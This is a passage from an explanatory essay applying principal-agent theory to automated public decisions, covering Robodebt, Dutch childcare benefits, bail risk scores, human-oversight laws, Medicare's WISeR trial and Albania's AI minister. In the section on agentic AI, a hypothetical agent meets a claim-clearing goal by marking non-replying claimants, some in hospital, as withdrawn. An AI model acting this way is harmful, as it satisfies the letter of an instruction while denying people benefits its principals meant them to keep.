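The warnings here resemble those in Australia. In March 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the tax administration had treated the parents in the 2014 case wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and members of parliament learned of it only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017, without success. Parents who objected could wait a long time for an answer, and judges upheld the strict rule against those who went to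 court. Two members of parliament and several journalists eventually made the affair public.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported, in *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax administration, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed a law that left too little room for individual circumstances. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, reached similarly severe conclusions about all three branches of the state. From 2021 the government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a decision on compensation for further losses.

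### Whose instructions the software followed

The three systems used different methods, but in each case the principal or the agent had a financial or political reason not to look for errors.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Parliament and the Cabinet | The state legislature and governor | Parliament and the cabinet |
| Agent | The payments department | The unemployment agency | The tax administration |
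| What was hidden, and from whom | Averaging and the legal advice, from Cabinet; the calculation, from claimants | The number of errors, from the legislature; often the accusation itself, from the claimant | The reasons for a score, from the officials checking it; the internal legal advice, from parliament |
| Channels that failed | The tribunal and the Ombudsman | The questionnaire, the helpline and appeals | Objections, the courts and the Ombudsman |
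| Reason not to look | Promised savings | Income from penalties | Political pressure and the cost of the anti-fraud work |

Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match. But the student in the example would have received a demand for 3,250 even without these faults, because averaging was part of the plan. Michigan's automatic findings when people did not reply were also planned, so better programming would not have prevented them either.

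These cases mostly support Bovens and Zouridis, provided that "designers" includes the managers and policy officials who decide what a system is for, since programmers did not choose to make claimants disprove their debts. But "discretion" is the wrong word for Robodebt, because discretion covers only decisions that the law allows. The system let officials apply an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people without the cooperation of thousands of compliance officers, some of whom might have objected.

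The Dutch case fits the theory less well. Officials still examined the selected files and signed the demands, and the harshest rule came from how the tax administration and the courts read a statute. The designers of the risk model influenced who came under suspicion, but not how much a family had to repay.

### The case against caseworkers

Caseworkers' decisions were not always fair before automation. In the early days of Dutch student grants, officials decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis write that the computer "will not look out the window". They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in 2000, which found that the legal quality of decisions in similar agencies improved greatly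 when expert systems fully supported the decision-making.

The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand compared applicants for US disability insurance whose cases had gone to different examiners. They estimated in 2013 that for about 23 per cent of applicants, the result depended on which examiner they got. A consistent computer program would remove this element of chance, but it might do so by refusing everyone in that group.

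In Michigan's review, findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those MiDAS made alone, though the comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, 44 per cent of the findings involving staff were wrong, which suggests that adding a person is a weak safeguard if that person works under the same instructions and incentives. How well officials review a computer's recommendation is a separate question, which researchers have studied in experiments.

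Inconsistency among caseworkers can help a principal detect errors. If one caseworker refuses 60 per cent of claims and a colleague refuses 20 per cent of similar ones, a manager can see that something is wrong and investigate. Comparing offices does not reveal a mistake that a program makes in all of them, so the principal depends more heavily on complaints and outside audits.

Even a lawful and accurate system has to give up some fairness to gain consistency. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver go with a warning, depending partly on the impression the driver made. Cameras and fixed fines ended that favouritism in most cases. But Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing.

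## 2011 to 2026: officials who decide with an algorithm's advice

Many courts and agencies that use predictive software leave the final decision to an official, as the Dutch tax administration did with the applications its model had flagged. The software records what it recommended, which gives the principal a point of comparison it seldom had before. A court administrator, for example, can count how often each judge departs from the advice and look at what happened afterwards.

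An override is still hard to interpret. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may have information the software lacks, may worry less than the legislature does about new offences, or may have misjudged the defendant. The legislature has reason to welcome the override only in the first case.

Most of the evidence comes from American criminal courts between 2011 and 2020. Their software was much simpler than today's AI and typically added up points for facts such as earlier convictions and missed court dates.

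### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions under which the defendant may go free until trial. One common condition is money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot pay. Kentucky's judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, the state told them to consider this prediction and recommended that they not set money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk.

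The American Constitution Society (2018), a network of lawyers, reported that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the reform, found that judges changed the bail they set more than they changed who went free, and that they gradually returned to their old habits.

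Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. High-risk defendants received no lenient recommendation before or after June 2011, so they served as the comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 50 per cent more likely to avoid money bail. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the predictions. After accounting for those judges, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

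The recommendation contained no new facts about the defendant, but Albright suggests that it mattered because it reduced the blame a judge could expect for a bad outcome. Suppose a defendant has a 10 per cent chance of committing an offence if released without money bail, and the judge would count the resulting criticism as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 1. If setting money bail means a loss of only 0.8 in extra work and regret, the judge will set it. A judge who can point to an official recommendation might face only half the criticism. The expected loss from releasing the defendant without money bail then falls to 0.5, so the judge does not set it.

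Elections seem to affect judges in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so following the software more often under closer attention from voters did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

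Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the state's lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. It is less clear whether the reform widened the racial gap in detention overall. Stevenson found no such effect after allowing for different trends in different parts of the state.

In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. An early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But the final version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, partly because judges departed from the advice in systematic ways, particularly by being lenient towards young defendants. Youth strongly predicts further crime, but judges have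 long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame.

Sentencing law lets judges consider how much punishment a person deserves as well as how to prevent crime, but the software predicted only reoffending. A legislature that wanted only to prevent crime would regard the Virginia judges' leniency as disobedience, but their overrides may instead show that the software had too narrow an aim. A legislature therefore cannot determine from the number of overrides whether to correct the judges or the software.

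### Whether judges improve on the software

Bail is easier to study because the law usually gives judges one aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct before trial low. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The software recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 54 per cent of these recommendations and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, or 18 per cent overall.

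A lenient judge may release more people who go on to offend simply because that judge releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest scores.

The other problem is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released. Where no judge released everyone, they extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent.

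They found that judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release, although this last estimate is imprecise. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that if the court had released everybody, the rate would have been only 14.7 per cent. (The number of offences would still have risen, since 14.7 per cent of all defendants is more than 15.9 per cent of the 83 per cent who went free.)

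The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and in similar cases, but seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

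A court would struggle to identify the skilled judges, although it would make sense to let only them override the software. Experience, politics and a law degree did not predict skill, although former police officers were less likely to have it. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the software but could not reliably say which ones, even with more than three years of data.

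The results also depend on what counts as a good decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk assessment in some randomly chosen cases. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk assessment, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate.

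This seems to contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues, but Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the judge and the software at the same release rate. Software that recommends bail too readily can do badly in their comparison even if it ranks defendants well. Language models have also improved a great deal since the one they tested, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model would do.

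### Deference and stereotypes

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine, such as following its advice despite clear evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites many studies that found it, including among experts. For example, London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

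Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for the same bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group concerned. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong with human advice as with the algorithm's.

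The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also knew they were in a study, and it did not put them under the time pressure that gives a busy caseworker a reason to defer to the software.

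### When to let a biased official decide

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu 2024) models this arrangement as a principal–agent problem. The principal designs a prediction that both parties see. For each case, the principal then either acts on the prediction or hands the decision to an official, who has extra information but may want something different. In the model, both parties understand the situation and draw correct conclusions from what they see.

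Suppose a benefit agency has 900 claims, half of them valid, and considers a wrong award as bad as a wrong refusal. It therefore wants to award any claim that is at least 50 per cent likely to be valid. Its caseworker fears criticism for wrong awards, so will award only claims that are at least 70 per cent likely to be valid. The caseworker also interviews each claimant and forms an impression that is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the software predicts.

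Half the claims are valid. A good impression raises the probability that a claim is valid to 80 per cent, and a bad one lowers it to 20 per cent. Without software, the caseworker awards the benefit after a good impression and refuses it after a bad one, as the agency would, and makes 720 correct decisions.

The agency now introduces the most accurate score it can build. The score puts 300 claims in a strong group, of which 90 per cent are valid, and 600 in a weak group, of which 30 per cent are valid. A good impression multiplies the odds that a claim is valid by 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the weak group, the odds rise from 3/7 to 12/7, a probability of 63 per cent. The agency would award such a claim, but the caseworker will not, so all 600 weak claims are refused and the interviews are wasted.

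In the strong group, a bad impression lowers the probability only from 90 to 69 per cent. The agency would still award the benefit, but the caseworker refuses it. If the caseworker decides these claims, 240 of the 300 decisions are correct, compared with 270 if the agency awards them all.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions out of 900 |
|---|---|
| No score; the caseworker decides | 720 |
| Accurate score; the agency decides without interviews | 690 |
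| Accurate score; the caseworker decides | 660 |
| Less accurate score (see below); the agency decides strong claims and the caseworker the rest | 738 |
| Accurate score; a caseworker who shares the agency's 50 per cent standard decides | 750 |

Xu proves that delegation is strictly better than acting alone if and only if the official's information could lead to either decision and the principal would agree with both. In the example, a bad impression must lower the probability below 50 per cent and a good one must raise it above 70 per cent. The agency should hand over a claim when its prediction is uncertain, and keep it when the prediction is certain enough that an interview would rarely change the decision. As the ally principle implies, the agency does best with an official who shares its standard.

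More surprisingly, a better-informed official can make worse decisions, because they are confident enough in their impressions to act on the bias. If the caseworker's impressions were right only 70 per cent of the time, a strong claim would still have a 79 per cent chance of being valid after a bad impression, so the caseworker would award all 300 strong claims and get 270 right.

The example also shows why the most accurate prediction can be the wrong one to supply. Suppose the agency takes 120 of the 300 strong claims at random and labels them weak. The weak group now has 720 claims, of which 40 per cent are valid. A good impression at interview raises this to 73 per cent, which is enough to persuade the caseworker, so the caseworker starts to use the interviews and gets 576 of the 720 right. The agency awards the remaining 180 strong claims itself and gets 162 right, for a total of 738.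 Relabelling only 80 strong claims would be slightly better, with a total of 742.

An agency should hesitate before copying this design. All 120 hidden claimants would have received the benefit under the accurate score, but under this design about 22 people with valid claims lose it after a bad interview. A court might object that the agency knew their claims were strong and hid this from the official deciding them. Xu also recommends testing whether officials would notice such a design and stop trusting the software.

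In the model, officials interpret evidence perfectly and differ from the principal only in what they want. This cannot explain the bail results. A judge who correctly combined the score with other information would do at least as well as the score alone at the same release rate, however strict or lenient the judge was. Most of the judges did worse, so many were probably making mistakes, unless they were pursuing aims the law does not allow. Changing their incentives would not correct these mistakes.

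### Laws that require a human

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. Green examined 41 laws and policy documents of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does for decisions with serious effects. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

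Green argues that these policies require people to do something they do badly. An agency usually adopts software because the software predicts better than staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its errors. Explaining how the software reached its answer does not reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong answers more. An agency can also easily satisfy a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve everything.

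Green thinks the larger danger is that such rules make flawed software look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit's police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy". Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and his department, rather than the officers, had chosen to use it.

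In principal–agent terms, the official at the end of the chain bears the penalty for a decision made further up, so the people who buy and design the software have less incentive to make sure it works. Green would instead require an agency to justify the software in writing, with evidence that any human review improves decisions, and to get public approval before using it.

There is still a good case for keeping human review. Green acknowledges an evaluation showing that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk model's errors. The best bail judges also outperformed their software, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff took part. An official can notice faults that accuracy scores don't measure, such as the unlawful rule behind Robodebt.

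How an official works with the software may matter as much as whether an official is involved at all. Green suggests that agencies test procedures such as having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, which has helped in some experiments. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. That would discourage careless overrides, but it would also make it easier for busy officials to accept the recommendation than to override it.

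The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. The Act is meant to make human review more than a formality. Systems that help public authorities decide who is entitled to essential benefits count as "high-risk" under the Act. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

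Xu treats Article 14 as a duty to delegate every decision to a human, which in the example would produce the worst result in the table. The Act requires only that somebody be able to intervene, so an agency could comply while letting the software handle strong claims. Canada's federal rules are closer to the duty Xu describes, since they require a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Even the EU's more flexible duty depends on having enough competent people to carry it out.

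Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the department's networks. Rojas was talking about IT, not benefit claims, and an adviser at the US customs agency took the opposite view at the same event. But a similar shortage of staff could affect any office that must review what its software does.

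Suppose software handles 1,000 claims a day and an official can review 50 of them properly, at just under ten minutes each. Reviewing every claim takes 20 officials. If cuts leave only two, they can give every claim less than a minute or review 100 claims properly. A law that requires a human decision on every claim pushes the office towards the first option, which is close to automatic approval.

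Reviewing 100 randomly chosen claims would be more useful against a mistake that the software repeats. If it wrongly refused 5 per cent of claims and a careful reviewer could recognise the error, the officials would have more than a 99 per cent chance of seeing an example on the first day. A mistake that affected one claim in 2,000 would appear in their sample about once every 20 working days, and by then the software would have made it about ten times.

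## 2016 to 2026: software suppliers and AI agents join the chain of delegation

An official who checks a sample of decisions may discover that the software keeps making a mistake, but somebody still has to find out why. This is harder if the agency bought the software from a company that will not explain how it works. The company is then another agent in the chain, and it also has owners who expect a profit.

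### A risk score with a secret formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee a traffic officer. The judge refused probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him likely to reoffend. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weight the program gave each fact as a trade secret. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

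In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the facts behind the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required that future scores come with written warnings to judges, including one that the scoring method is secret, and barred judges from letting the score determine the sentence.

Checking the facts does not reveal errors in how the program weighs them. A defendant can confirm that he is 31 and has two earlier convictions, but if the program gives far too much weight to his age, he cannot show it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, because the lawyers on both sides could answer few of its questions about the program. The state could have made disclosure a condition of the purchase, while Northpointe still wanted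 the sale.

### How Medicare pays companies to review treatments

The US health insurance programme Medicare has given private companies a larger role. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One company in each state uses AI tools to review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and risk not being paid.

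The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave its reasons in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing services that patients do not need. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Some of these services, such as unnecessary surgery, can harm patients. CMS also had some evidence that advance approval works. After Medicare introduced it for five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million to $35 million.

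Medicare's ordinary contractors receive the cost of the reviews they carry out. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the payment for each denial of a request is

*B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*.

*B* is the average amount Medicare has recently paid when patients in the state received the service. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the service that the ordinary contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. The multiplier *q* is 1 if the company's quality score is at least 85 per cent, 0.95 if it is from 60 to 84, and 0.9 if it is lower.

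Suppose a treatment usually costs Medicare $1,000 and the ordinary contractors used to reject 3 per cent of claims for it. A company earns nothing for an approval. For each denial, it earns $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $242.50 if it has a good quality score and $218.25 if it has the worst score.

CMS added several safeguards. A clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can discuss it with another clinician. The company loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal after Medicare refuses to pay. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a company's contract. The trial excludes emergency care.

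### What a company gains from a wrong denial

These safeguards leave much of the cost of errors with other people:

| Decision | Effect on the company | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denial | It earns the payment | Medicare saves money, and the patient avoids an unnecessary treatment |
| Wrong denial that stands | It earns the payment, unless an audit lowers its quality score | The patient goes without the treatment or pays for it |
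| Wrong denial that the doctor gets reversed in time | It earns nothing and pays for another review | The patient waits, and the doctor's staff do more paperwork |
| Wrong approval | It earns nothing | Medicare pays for an unnecessary treatment, which may harm the patient |

Suppose a clinician's review costs the company $40, while its software can approve a request for almost nothing. If the company wrongly denies valid requests for the $1,000 treatment, and doctors get 60 per cent of these denials reversed at the first attempt, the company makes an average profit of

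0.4 × 242.50 − 40 − 0.6 × 40 = $33

on each one. It would lose money only if doctors reversed more than about 72 per cent of them. A doctor whose staff are busy, or who can offer the patient something else, may not try.

The quality score changes this calculation only slightly. A company that fell from the best band to the worst could recover the lost income by making 11 per cent more denials that stand, not counting the cost of reviewing them. A company already in the worst band would lose no more income through the multiplier if its accuracy fell further. The threat of losing the contract probably deters companies more, but its effect depends on how many wrong denials the audits find and how willing CMS is to act.

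Another safeguard could give companies a reason to deny requests. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and win approval for at least 90 per cent of them become exempt from review for a year or more, and a company earns nothing from denying an exempt doctor's requests. If a doctor has made ten requests and the company has denied one, a second denial would prevent the exemption and preserve a possible source of income.

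The formula can also overstate or understate savings. If the ordinary contractors would have rejected 3 claims in 100, and the WISeR company denies those 3 and 7 more, only the 7 extra denials save Medicare anything new. But the company is paid for all 10 at a 3 per cent discount, which is equivalent to full payment for 9.7. It earns nothing when a doctor decides not to request a doubtful treatment, although Medicare saves the whole cost.

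The contract barely accounts for what happens to patients afterwards. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the quality adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness. CMS plans to watch for signs of harm, such as more hospital admissions or painkiller prescriptions, and says it may later adjust payments based on other measures. For now, the contract resembles the multitask model's bonus for closing claims, with a weaker reward for getting them right.

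### What WISeR has done so far

Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

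Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may also have been delayed. The gap was widest in the first three months, when the companies had large backlogs, and then narrowed.

EFF, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial and has published about 1,000 pages of them. The records show that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the company assigned to Washington, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours. A month before the trial began, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

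Approval rates in Texas were also low at first. Companies initially approved 62 per cent of requests there, rising to 84 per cent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised by EFF and reported by AASM, an association of sleep medicine specialists. Private Medicare plans approve 92 per cent nationally, but the comparison is rough because CMS chose treatments for WISeR that it thought doctors often overused. Still, if 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first later succeeded, many patients waited for treatment that met Medicare's rules.

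CMS responded to complaints. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, questioned Virtix's pattern of denials, and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. Fire-alarm oversight worked faster here than in Robodebt, perhaps because doctors know when a company has denied a request and have staff who can complain. But it did not solve the problem at once. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

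It is unclear how much the AI matters. EFF found little information about the companies' systems. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* cites an unnamed engineer who said that the software differs little from older programs for analysing claims, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. According to CMS's documents, the companies' clinicians make those decisions. If the engineer is right, the companies' incentive to deny care has less effect than the contract suggests, but CMS has misdescribed who is responsible.

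Congress had no formal chance to review WISeR before it began. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to both chambers first. CMS's parent department had argued that the plan was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had already voted to ban spending on the trial, but its bill stalled. The temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to include a ban in its replacement.

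### Three relations in one office

WISeR involves a government and its suppliers, but an agency that uses AI agents also has other relationships to manage. *New development* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management*, distinguishes the relationships between a user and an AI agent, between senior officials and junior officials who use AI agents, and between a government and the company that develops its AI. In each, information asymmetry and differing goals can lead to what the article calls "delegation drift".

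**A user and an AI agent.** *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) points out that people give AI agents a goal and boundaries instead of directing each step. Suppose a caseworker tells an agent to clear 200 incomplete benefit claims and forbids it to refuse any. The agent writes to the claimants for the missing documents, waits a week, and marks the claims of those who have not replied as "withdrawn". It has reached the goal and kept within the boundaries, but some of the people who did not reply were in hospital. Whether software can have aims of its own is disputed, but here an incomplete instruction is enough to cause the loss. The caseworker could find the mistake in the agent's log, but would need time to read 200 entries.

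**A senior official and a junior official with an AI agent.** ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. A senior official who receives a draft must judge whether the junior official who submitted it understood the subject. A clear and thorough draft used to be some evidence of this because, in the terms of Holmström's model, it was more likely to come from an official who had worked hard. If an AI agent can produce an equally polished draft whether or not the official worked hard, the polish carries no information about effort. The senior official would have to ask questions that only someone who had studied the evidence could answer.

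Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. For example, an agency might struggle to defend a limit on truck drivers' hours in court if the limit came from an AI-written draft and no official could remember the reason for it. Court review could help Congress control agencies, since judges would catch some poorly reasoned rules, but only when somebody can afford to sue.

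Innovaccer, a government software supplier, warned CMS that its software was unfinished, but CMS decided not to delay the trial. CMS knew of the problem a month in advance, so the agent was hardly concealing its work. A supplier may be less open when telling the truth would lose it the contract.

One error can pass through all three relations. If the AI agent wrongly closes claims, the supplier can blame the caseworker's instruction, the caseworker can blame the software, and the senior official can point out that the monthly figures looked excellent.

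### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. He wanted public tenders to be "100% free of corruption". Corruption has long been an obstacle to Albania's membership of the European Union. Diella had begun earlier that year as a chatbot that helped people use online government services. The national information technology agency developed it with Microsoft, and *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms* (Jasperse, 2025) describes it as an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's cloud.

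Diella's legal position is weaker than its title suggests. Jasperse, a lawyer from Albania, argues that the constitution assumes ministers are human beings who can answer for their actions, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he seems to have kept legal responsibility, with Diella as a new tool.

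The idea has some merit as a remedy for bribery, because a company cannot bribe Diella itself. But it can still bribe the officials who write the tender conditions, give Diella its instructions, or choose which documents it sees. If a tender for an ambulance fleet requires a feature that only one manufacturer offers, even an honest evaluator will choose that manufacturer. Software may even make such favouritism safer for the official, who can say that an incorruptible machine made the decision.

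To detect this, outsiders need to know how Diella evaluates bids. Jasperse reports that by October 2025 the government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, how it reaches decisions or how well it performs. In December, anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the agency that developed Diella and a deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case shows why replacing the minister may not be enough, although it does not show that anyone tampered with Diella.

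### When an agency cannot take the work back

A government can in principle dismiss a supplier that performs badly, but it may have lost the staff who could do the work instead, a problem known as lock-in. The economist Oliver Williamson described the general pattern, in which many firms compete for the first contract but the winner faces much less competition at renewal.

Suppose an agency spends 10 million a year on its own staff to review claims. A supplier offers to do the work for 7 million a year, so the agency signs a five-year contract and lets its reviewers go. When the contract ends, the agency would have to spend 15 million to hire and train new reviewers and 50 million to employ them for the next five years. If no other company can do the work for less, the supplier can charge up to 65 million for a second five-year contract.

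The agency could instead keep a few experienced reviewers for 1 million a year, so that rebuilding the full team would cost only 5 million.

| Arrangement | Years 1–5 (millions) | Years 6–10 (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency does the work itself | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The supplier does it, and the agency keeps no reviewers | 35 | Up to 65 | Up to 100 |
| The supplier does it, and the agency keeps a small team | 40 | Up to 55 | Up to 95 |

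Without the small team, the higher price of the second contract can cancel all the agency's savings on the first. A third contract at the second contract's price would leave the agency worse off than if it had never used the supplier. By then the supplier is in a better position than the agency to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, although the standard model assumes that the principal can make one.

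The retained reviewers can also recheck some of the supplier's decisions and recognise a bad explanation, which is hard for an agency whose staff no longer know how to do the work. Managers may still be tempted to cut these reviewers, because the saving appears in this year's budget and the higher price appears only when the contract is renewed, perhaps under another minister.

An agency can also protect itself in the first contract by securing ownership of its data, the right to inspect the software and the supplier's help in moving to a competitor. These terms are worth less if nobody at the agency knows how to use them. CMS is in a fairly strong position with WISeR, because its ordinary contractors still process claims and appeals in all six states and could probably take over the reviews. That would become harder if CMS extended the trial to the whole country and those contractors dismissed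 their own medical reviewers.

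## 2018 to 2026: the dispute over whether algorithms change the assumptions

Since 2018 economists, lawyers and computer scientists have argued about how far principal–agent theory applies to machines. The standard model describes a software supplier fairly well, since a supplier that raises its price at renewal wants a profit. It is less clear whether the model also describes the software, because a program has no use for money and no alternative employment. They disagree most about two of the theory's six assumptions: that the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, and that the principal cannot see what the agent does.

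### The case that the model still applies

Wuttke and colleagues accept that AI has no intentions, but argue that it still fits the theory because governments give it tasks and its outputs affect citizens. They match it to each of the theory's assumptions.

Nobody disputes that the agent's action affects the principal. Software that reviews tax returns or flags suspected fraud, for example, changes who gets money. Wuttke and colleagues also think that AI makes it harder for the principal to see the agent's action. Many current systems use deep learning, in which training adjusts a very large number of internal values. Even expert administrators struggle to work out how those values produced a particular decision.

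Their counterpart to differing preferences is more original. Software does not shirk, but biased training data, a mistake in the model or a badly defined objective can make its outputs depart from what the principal wants. They treat this as a new kind of difference in preferences, with a technical cause rather than a motive.

The definition of agency loss partly supports them, since it does not mention motives. If a program gets wrong 60 claims that a faithful caseworker would have got right, the agency loss is the same as if a caseworker had made those mistakes by skimming the files.

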